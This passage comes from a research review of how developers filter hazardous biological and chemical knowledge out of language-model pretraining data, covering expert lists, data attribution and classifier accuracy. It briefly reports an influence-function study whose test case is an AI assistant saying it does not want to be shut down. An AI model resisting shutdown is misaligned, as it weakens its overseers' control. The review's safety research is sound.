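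Neighbours can still be useful for measurement. Books and papers that cover heart valves often cover transplants too, so a model that can answer questions about one can usually answer questions about the other. But the correlation may not hold when a developer uses the exam to decide what to remove. A filter that removed only the papers on valves would lower the model's score and leave its knowledge of transplants intact.

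Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to test whether their benchmark was a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge. They concluded that it was, because two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the published ones, and scores on both sets fell together after unlearning. This is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge occur together, but it doesn't show that one depends on the other. Unlearning also lowered one model's accuracy on a general virology exam. Zephyr-7B fell from 52 to 23 per cent, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while its accuracy in college biology stayed at about 65 per cent. If the method erased virology as a whole, it would have lowered scores on both sets of questions whether or not the withheld answers depended on the published ones.

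Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, and they allow that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. They also describe some of the biology material as knowledge that an unskilled person can easily find online. Because it is so easy to find, this material is safe to publish, but removing it from a model may achieve little.

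They also answer the objection that the real obstacles to an attack are materials and equipment, not knowledge. They argue that automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. Knowledge of a worse threat also raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are sensible reasons to include knowledge in a threat model, but they don't show that any particular piece of knowledge is necessary.

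The list has nevertheless become the basis of a filter. Li and colleagues had collected the research papers behind their biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from this collection of 24,453 documents. They then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms, and found that about 8.4 per cent of the main dataset's documents did. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, while a milder version used a second classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to return some of them late in training.

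O'Brien and colleagues then used the WMDP questions to test the filtered models' knowledge, so the experts' choices shaped both the filter and the test. If the experts overlooked a topic, the test didn't cover it and the filter probably left it in the data.

### Rules, tiers and government lists

A list can also consist of rules written in ordinary language. Anthropic uses such a list, which it calls a constitution, to build the classifiers that screen conversations with its models. The constitution describes permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model writes examples of each to train the classifiers.

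Li and colleagues used a simpler written rule to collect cybersecurity texts for their unlearning experiments. They asked a language model to rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those that scored 9 or more. A passage qualified if it contained enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack, so a textbook that discussed attacks without such detail did not qualify. Outsiders can read and debate such a rule, and it can catch documents that contain none of the expected keywords. But how much detail counts as enough depends on the model's rating, and the rule selects instructions but misses the foundational knowledge from which a capable model might reconstruct them.

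Several groups have proposed tiers for biological measurements and sequences, which specialised models train on instead of prose. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they expect the data to contribute to dangerous capabilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Access becomes stricter with each level above it: first managed access, then proof of identity, then approval of the intended use and finally screening in advance. At the two highest levels, scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. The scheme covers newly created data and would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

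The tiers rest on the assumption that training data mainly gives a model abilities closely related to the data's content. Bloomfield and colleagues call their scheme a set of hypotheses, and acknowledge that some existing models work without the kind of data the scheme treats as most important. They write that the tiers will need revision if models can generalise far enough from more ordinary data.

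Maiwald and colleagues partially tested this assumption by leaving viral proteins out of the training data for protein models. This mostly harmed performance on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans. The effect grew as the models increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The result supports the assumption for one very broad category of data, but it doesn't show experts which items within the category matter, or how much a person trying to cause harm would lose without them.

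*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for controls on biological data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sets out risk levels for finished tools rather than data, and criteria for who may use them. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports on a RAND study that recommends nine measures. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, favours large projects to produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, but with tiers of access that reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Owens also notes that restrictions on public data could slow scientific progress.

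Governments had such lists long before language models. Export-control regulations cover technologies whose transfer abroad may need a licence. Under United States policy on dual-use research, scientists must consider whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this standard as vague and point out that the policy applies only to institutions that accept government research money. Their own definitions are also vague for now, since each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They want later technical documents to replace such phrases with objective rules.

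Developers can take topics from these government lists, but the lists are hard to turn into a filter. An official who reviews an experiment can ask the scientist what it is for, but a classifier can use only the text of a document, whose author may have had a purpose unrelated to the hazard.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers publish far less about their lists than academic researchers do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company used its moderation software and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

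OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers this in one sentence, which says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset reduces a model's exposure to a subject but does not eliminate it, since a fact that appears in twenty of the documents would still appear in about ten.

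An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether the list covers only instructions or also the science behind them. O'Brien and colleagues observed in their 2025 blog post that no model provider that reported filtering had described its method, how much data it removed or what effect the removal had. The omission matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

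OpenAI fine-tuned the finished gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This test provides useful evidence about the model but little evidence about the list. To measure what the filter contributed, OpenAI would have had to compare the model with one trained on the unfiltered data.

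### Skill that nobody has written down

All these lists consist of things that somebody has recorded, so they can't fully capture tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. An example is judging by eye whether cells in a dish are healthy. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the 1990s that designing nuclear weapons relied so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability could be lost if designers stopped passing it on. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew a similar conclusion from the history of biological weapons programmes. In both accounts, a lack of hands-on skill was a bigger obstacle than a lack of written facts.

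If they are right, filtering documents affects the smaller obstacle. But the programmes they studied had no assistant that could look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what had gone wrong. Troubleshooting guides and internet forums also record some practical skill. Li and colleagues included troubleshooting questions for this reason, and OpenAI also tested gpt-oss on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

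In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help people who lack this skill. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave them all four hours of training in using AI models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

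The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks, which ranged from accurate pipetting to growing human cells, together modelled a process for producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

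The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that was far from statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference.

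Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI models was ahead on 21 of them. They combined the results for all tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI assistance may even have lowered the chance of success. They chose this combined analysis after the trial, when it was clear that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

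So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36 per cent of the time. The participants also had a working laboratory stocked with the materials, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying out a whole project, so the results can't show whether a novice could manage such a project alone.

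These results also don't set a limit on what later models can contribute. In one task, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that more capable models may avoid. Many participants had trouble getting good answers, and 40 per cent of those with AI models never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In August 2026, Owens reports, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer this kind of ability for general use in its most capable model.

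The trial also can't show whether written knowledge is a prerequisite, because both groups could read whatever they found online. It measured what a model adds to that reading. To learn what a filter achieves, researchers would need a third group using a model trained without the listed material. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so a list that covers only text would miss useful video demonstrations. That could matter for a model that also trains on video.

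### Who checks the list?

The trial is an unusual check on expert judgement because specialists forecast its results beforehand. Subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong records expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Growing cells, which was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor, turned out much easier than the researchers had assumed. Both errors were about which steps would stop a novice, and anyone who lists prerequisites has to make the same kind of judgement.

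The additional experts who reviewed WMDP's biology and chemistry questions judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, not whether an attacker would need the answer. Experts who agree about one may disagree about the other. The reviewers didn't even have to agree about sensitivity, because the team dropped every question that anyone flagged.

A developer has a good reason to keep a detailed list private, because an attacker could learn from it what specialists consider important. But secrecy also keeps other specialists from noticing what is missing. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would publish general rules, scientists would classify their own data under them, and a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral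 body. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the organisations that fund or conduct the research to make the final decision. Their board would not oversee the ordinary web text that developers of language models filter.

Developers could allow some scrutiny without publishing the list. They could report how much data they removed and how the removal affected harmless abilities, since an attacker would learn little from either. They could also show the full list to outside specialists in confidence and publish the specialists' recommendations. OpenAI did something similar for its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, and listed in the model card which outside recommendations it adopted and which it declined.

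Another check is to have two teams draw up lists independently and compare them. Suppose one team lists 60 items and the other lists 50, with 40 items on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's items. If its 50 items are also two thirds of all relevant items, there are 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70 different items, so about five are missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated, but experts who learned from the same textbooks tend to forget the same things, so the true number of missing items is probably higher.

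## Can the training data show which documents feed a capability?

Data attribution starts from a trained model's performance on a task and estimates how much each part of the training data contributed, whatever that part is about. It could therefore uncover documents that experts miss when they list prerequisites by subject, such as a veterinary manual that helps a model treat people. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering on estimated influence as a possible alternative to filtering with a classifier that recognises a subject.

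Retraining the model without each document in turn would take hundreds of millions of training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews a shortcut that statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates, without retraining, how the model would change if a document had slightly more weight in training.

### How an influence function works

Let θ stand for the model's weights after training, z for one training document, and L(z, θ) for the model's loss on that document. Training has chosen θ to minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N documents. Let f(θ) measure the ability of interest, for example the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct answers in a medical exam. The influence of z on f is

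influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇f(θ) lists, for each weight, the rate at which f changes as that weight increases. ∇L(z, θ) is the same kind of list for the loss on z. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how J curves around θ, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means that the first list is written as a row, so the product is a single number.

To derive the formula, suppose a developer adds a small extra weight ε to z. Training then minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) and arrives at new weights θ_ε. The slope is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0. The new weights are close to the old ones, where ∇J was also zero, so ∇J(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ). Solving for the shift in the weights gives

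θ_ε − θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this shift by ∇f(θ)ᵀ gives the change in f, and dividing by ε gives the influence. If the influence is positive, more weight on z would improve the ability.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which it always outputs as its prediction. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to their average, 5. The gradient of the loss on 9 is then 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. If f is the prediction, ∇f is 1, so the influence of the 9 is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. Each number is one third of the training data, so leaving out the 9 means setting ε to −1/3. The formula predicts that the output will fall by 4/3, from 5 to about 3.67. Retraining without the 9 would actually give 3, the average of 2 and 4.

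The estimate is wrong because removing a third of the data is a large change. With a million examples this error would be negligible, but language models introduce other errors. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but developers tend to stop training before then.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing

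Matlin and colleagues' *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* distinguishes three questions, and the three-number model shows how much the answers can differ.

| Change | What it measures | Result for the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove z | f(θ₋z) − f(θ) | Prediction falls by 2, from 5 to 3 |
| Reweight z | ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0 | Prediction rises at a rate of 4 per unit of weight |
| Change the mixture from w to w′ | f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w) | With another 4 in place of the 9, prediction falls by 1.67, to 3.33 |

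Influence functions estimate how a model would change if training documents were given more or less weight. But a developer who filters a corpus usually replaces the removed text with other text, which can itself teach part of the unwanted ability.

### Documents that duplicate each other

Suppose exactly two documents in a corpus state that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and a model can learn the fact from either one. If the developer removes one, the model still learns the fact from the other, so each document has a removal score of zero. The two scores add up to zero, but if the developer removes both documents, the model does not learn the fact. A developer who filtered out only high-scoring documents would keep both and conclude that nothing in the corpus taught the model about metformin.

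Influence functions have much the same weakness. Once the model predicts "metformin" with near certainty, giving either document a little more weight can hardly improve the prediction, so both scores are close to zero.

The opposite error occurs when a capability needs two documents together. If a model can read Catalan only by combining a Spanish textbook with a Spanish–Catalan dictionary, removing either one eliminates the whole ability. Each document therefore gets full credit, and the scores add up to twice the loss from removing both. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state that the methods in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, assume that the effect of removing a set of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. That assumption can fail in both directions at once when a model can acquire a capability by alternative routes that each need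 several documents.

Quirke and colleagues note that the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, would solve the problem in principle. It averages a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added to the corpus. Each of the two metformin documents contributes the fact when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each scores one half. Computing this exactly for N documents takes 2ᴺ training runs, which is impossible for even a tiny corpus. The scores would also be hard to use for filtering. If twenty documents stated the fact, each would score only one twentieth, and removing nineteen of them would still leave the fact in the corpus.

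### What the scores reveal about language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had 300 million. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent so that H splits into manageable blocks. They also broke down documents' scores by token and found that influence sometimes came from a single phrase or sentence in a long passage, in which case removing the whole document also discards a lot of text that contributed nothing.

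One test case was an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training passages that most influenced the reply mostly shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", and included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. These have few words in common with the reply but share its theme of wanting to survive. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a developer who uses a small model to find the relevant documents may mostly find ones that only share words with the model's output.

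Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages, so deleting the few most influential would probably achieve little. The method also had a strange limitation. Influence fell almost to zero when a passage contained the key phrases in reverse order, so a document that names metformin before diabetes might be assigned almost no influence on a question that names diabetes first.

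Fact tracing applies attribution to single facts. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which the influential text often taught the model about the entity or the type of relation involved without stating the fact. For the metformin question, such text might include an article on how metformin was discovered, or a list of the usual first drugs for other diseases. A search for sentences that state the fact would miss both. These documents make the right answer more likely without containing it, which is the strongest reason to think that attribution could add something to an expert's list.

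However, such cases are hard to tell from mere resemblance. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores based on a single test question favour documents with similar wording. They cite research in which an ordinary keyword search matched or outperformed influence methods at finding the documents that stated a fact. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether a method can pick out the article that supports an answer from others on similar topics. It uses 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented things, so a model can only have learned about them from those articles. Filtering, though, requires finding everything that shaped the answer, not just a source that supports it.

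### Using influence to reduce toxicity

The best-documented attempt to filter training data by influence scores targets toxic language, not dangerous knowledge. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients for many toxic sentences to represent toxicity, scored every training document for its influence on toxicity, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

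Removing up to 10 per cent of the documents reduced toxicity by only 10 per cent at most. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent, but the model's perplexity rose by 21 per cent, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell by 13 per cent. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower values mean better predictions.

Coalson and colleagues traced the failure to the documents' ordinary content. Words like "the" and punctuation marks occur in toxic sentences as they do everywhere else, so documents full of them could score highly. A single score per document also hid short toxic passages in otherwise harmless text. In response, they subtracted each token's influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones, selected individual tokens instead of documents, and prioritised documents where high-scoring tokens were common. They selected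 about 2 per cent of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and penalised the model during training for giving those tokens a high probability.

The table compares this method with two simple filters. To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue each prompt 25 times and scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. They then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts.

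| Training | Toxicity, 160M model | Perplexity, 160M model | Toxicity, 1B model | Perplexity, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.557 | 25.84 | 0.585 | 18.74 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.413 | 25.63 | 0.458 | 18.48 |
| Remove documents a toxicity classifier flags | 0.339 | 25.63 | 0.375 | 18.58 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 26.77 | 0.118 | 22.22 |

IF-Guide clearly reduced toxicity the most, though the larger model's perplexity rose substantially. Part of its advantage may come from its penalty rather than from attribution, because the penalty teaches the model to avoid certain text, whereas the two filters only leave text out. Coalson and colleagues themselves consider removing tokens insufficient, because a model can still learn from whatever toxic text remains. For a dangerous subject, the penalty would also expose the model to the text that a filter is supposed to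 withhold.

Filtering with the classifier cut toxicity by 39 per cent in the smaller model with almost no loss of fluency, a better result than removing half the corpus by influence score. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the classifier, because the researchers also used it to measure toxicity afterwards. They also replaced the text it removed with clean text.

### Mapping a capability to regions of the corpus

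Influence scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged them over large groups in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They sorted documents from the training data of OLMo3-7B, an openly published model, by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 groups, such as questions and answers about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, and estimated each group's average influence on four multiple-choice tests. They call the link between an ability and the data behind it capability provenance.

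One test, SocialIQA, covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The other three cover social-science knowledge, school science, and knowledge of science and mathematics. Performance on SocialIQA depended on very different data from performance on the others. Across the 576 groups, influence on SocialIQA had a correlation of at most 0.22 with influence on any other test, while the correlations among the other three were 0.76 to 0.86. The most helpful group for SocialIQA was literature in a customer-support format, at 16 standard deviations above the average group. The same group scored well below average for both knowledge tests.

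An expert listing the prerequisites of social reasoning would be unlikely to include customer support for readers. The link makes some sense in hindsight, because the documents are short and full of "I" and "you", like a conversation. Attribution is attractive because it can suggest such unexpected links, but a plausible explanation found afterwards is weak evidence that the score is right.

Matlin and colleagues therefore tested the scores by unlearning. For each topic, they made one copy of the model forget the most influential documents and another copy forget random documents on the same topic, and repeated this with three random seeds. On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones. The difference was only about 0.2 points on the two knowledge tests, and on the school-science test random forgetting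 lowered accuracy slightly more. So the scores identified useful documents for only one ability out of four, and the effect there was small. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for training without the documents.

In a further test on two models with different training data, forgetting influential documents again did selective damage. But the map of helpful regions differed between the two corpora, so a developer couldn't simply reuse a map from someone else's model. The groups are also too broad to serve as a filter, because each may contain only a few documents that matter among thousands.

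### A test on dual-use knowledge

Only one published test of attribution appears to have used knowledge close to a biological hazard. Quirke and colleagues took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strictly filtered data and fine-tuned it on text, most of it collected for the WMDP exam. They estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the exam's biology questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens. This raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062 compared with fine-tuning on all the tokens, while leaving out a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003.

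This shows that attribution can distinguish more useful tokens from less useful ones within text that experts had already chosen as relevant, but not that it can find an unexpected prerequisite in a general corpus, which is the main reason for wanting it. Quirke and colleagues did not compare their scores with a classifier's, and raising the loss by 0.062 is far from eliminating the knowledge. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published a similar test in which researchers attributed dual-use knowledge to a pretraining corpus, removed the top-scoring documents and pretrained again.

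### Where the estimates break down

Quirke and colleagues also measured how well the main methods predict the effects of retraining. They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 400 times, each on a different subset of encyclopaedia articles, and compared the measured effects with the sums of the estimated scores.

| Method | Information it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
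| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved versions of the model | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is nearly exact here, and Quirke and colleagues recommend similar methods for filtering biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy matters most. But it has to retrace the whole training run, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run and much harder for pretraining. The IF-Guide experiments used EK-FAC and the capability-provenance study used TrackStar, both of which give weak estimates. Averaging over many documents or test questions reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias. We can learn little about redundancy even from MAGIC's high score, because a random subset of the data rarely omits every copy of a common fact. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies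 models that learn from artificially generated tables, finds that different tests of attribution methods can rank the methods differently.

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, in which parts of a network come to work together on a computation. Learning a prerequisite may cause such a change. In the parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned a hard task only when the data included its component tasks. Influence functions estimate how slightly reweighting the training data would change a finished network, and that estimate could easily fail to show that the network would never have learned the hard task without the component tasks.

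Attribution also requires a model that already has the capability being traced. If the model's test answers are only guesses, the estimates mostly reflect noise. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. Toxicity is easier to trace because even a 160-million-parameter model can be toxic, and Coalson and colleagues could use scores from a model of that size to choose tokens for models several times larger. A small model with no useful knowledge of a hazardous task can't be used this way. A developer could instead study a large model that has the capability, perhaps an earlier one it never released, but the scores may not carry over to a successor trained on different data.

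The scores also describe a training run that has already happened. Data that helped to form an ability may add little later, as Matlin and colleagues point out, and filtering changes the scores. Suppose a model learned Catalan from an English-language grammar and dictionary, so its Spanish texts scored near zero. If the developer removes the grammar, the next model may learn Catalan through Spanish instead. The developer would have to repeat the attribution, the filtering and a full pretraining run until no route remained.

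### Would a cheaper classifier do as well?

Large companies have enough computing power to score trillions of tokens with a small model. Coalson and colleagues needed about 7.5 hours on one advanced chip to score a billion tokens with their smallest model. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would take 75,000 chip-hours, or about 7.5 hours on 10,000 such chips. Larger models need far more computing time. The capability-provenance study used about 37,000 chip-hours with a 7-billion-parameter model and a sample of only 10.5 billion tokens. It is less clear whether the extra work produces a better filter than a classifier that only recognises the subject.

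Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared the two directly. They fine-tuned models on thousands of examples of bad advice in one field, such as careers, which also makes a model give harmful answers in unrelated fields. After training on all the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave such answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

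Every example in that dataset was bad advice, so the classifier had little to distinguish. When half of the examples were good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the rate of harmful answers about as much as filtering by influence did. A pretraining corpus is much more like this mixed dataset, since almost all of its documents have nothing to do with the hazard. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models, so influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them. A classifier's labels don't depend on the model being trained, so they can be reused for other models.

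Kowal and colleagues identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice, and scored each training example by how strongly it activated that direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and in many of their tests the method was about as good at finding the examples that made a model misbehave. Rathi and Radford likewise judge that their medical classifier was generally a good proxy for influence at scale.

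On present evidence, a developer who knows which subject to remove has little reason to prefer attribution to a good classifier. Attribution might still help check whether the list of subjects to remove is complete. A developer could score a sample of the corpus, look for influential documents outside the listed subjects, and ask experts whether they reveal a missing prerequisite. If they do, a classifier can learn to find similar documents in the rest of the corpus without further attribution. The results would need careful handling, because a record of which documents contribute to a dangerous skill would also help someone who wanted to train a model to have it. Matlin and colleagues warn of this in their position paper. They also propose comparing criteria derived from attribution with classifiers on a new corpus, using equal compute for each, including the compute used to find the criteria.

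## How accurately can a classifier find the material on the list?

A classifier has to find the listed material in the corpus, whether the list of prerequisites comes from experts or from data attribution. Almost everything in the corpus is irrelevant, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes. For example, the stricter keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent on a test set, and it removed 8.42 per cent of a corpus of about 410 million documents.

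If those rates held for the whole corpus, 44 per cent of the removed documents were relevant, which is 3.7 per cent of the corpus. The other removed documents, about 19 million or 4.7 per cent of the corpus, were harmless text that the filter discarded by mistake. A recall of 98 per cent means that the filter missed one relevant document for every 49 it caught, which comes to about 300,000 documents, or 0.08 per cent of the corpus.

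### Why test results need not hold for the corpus

Precision depends on how common the relevant documents are. Let p be their share of a collection, r the classifier's recall, and f the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table shows how a classifier that catches 98 per cent of medical documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others would perform on three collections of 100,000 documents.

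| Medical documents in the collection | Medical documents removed | Other documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 35,280 | 640 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 98 | 999 | 9% |

The test set that O'Brien and colleagues used resembled the first row, since about 36 per cent of its 30,330 documents were relevant. Its harmless documents were also unusually hard to classify, because most were biology papers, language-model rewrites of such papers, or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. The filter wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the harmless documents in the test set. The share must have been much lower in the corpus, where the filter flagged only 8.42 per cent of all documents.

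The published counts also support a lower estimate of the filter's precision. The researchers had a large language model label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged, and it marked only 11 per cent as relevant. If those pages were typical, the filter's precision on the corpus was about 11 per cent instead of 44, and it discarded some 31 million harmless documents instead of 19 million. The relevant documents it caught would then make up 0.96 per cent of the corpus. That is close to the 0.94 per cent flagged by the team's second classifier at a selective setting, although that classifier was trained partly on the same labels.

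The recall figure is even harder to carry over. Every web page in the test set was there because the keyword list had flagged it, so the set contained no web page that the list had missed. The 98 per cent therefore describes papers and rewritten papers, and the keywords themselves came from papers in the same collection. If the filter caught only 80 per cent of the relevant web pages, it left nearly a million of them in the corpus. (*Beyond Data Filtering* attributes the 44 and 98 per cent to a trained classifier, but they are the rates of the keyword list alone.)

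Glarou and Jaggi avoided these problems by testing a medical classifier on randomly sampled web documents. They had a language model label 50,000 documents five times each and used the majority label. They then trained the classifier on one part of the sample and tested it on another. The results at three thresholds show how much precision falls as recall rises.

| Documents that the classifier flags | Precision | Recall |
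|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring documents, up to 5% of all tokens | 94% | 51% |
| Documents above the threshold with the best F1 score | about 72% | 85% |
| Highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens | 45% | 99% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The best F1 here was 0.78, even though the classifier would rank a random medical document above a random non-medical one 98 per cent of the time. Non-medical documents are so numerous that even the small share ranked too high greatly reduces precision. For filtering, Glarou and Jaggi chose the 20 per cent cut, because the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15 per cent of the medical documents in the training data. As a result, more than half of the documents they removed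 were not medical. All these figures measure agreement with the labelling model, which had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand.

### A test on synthetic documents

Anthropic's experiment shows that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of the filter's effect. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of identifying information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it from pretraining data.

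| Method | How it judges a document | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model applies what it learned from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model compares the document with written rules | High |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned | A model fine-tuned on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
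| Loss comparison, prompted | The same comparison, but the model has the harmful text in its prompt | High |
| FastText | A simple program weighs the document's words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's larger models, produced harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests produced harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP exam. The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. The researchers left name matching out of this comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost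 too much, so they scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier, both alone and combined with either name matching or the prompted classifier.

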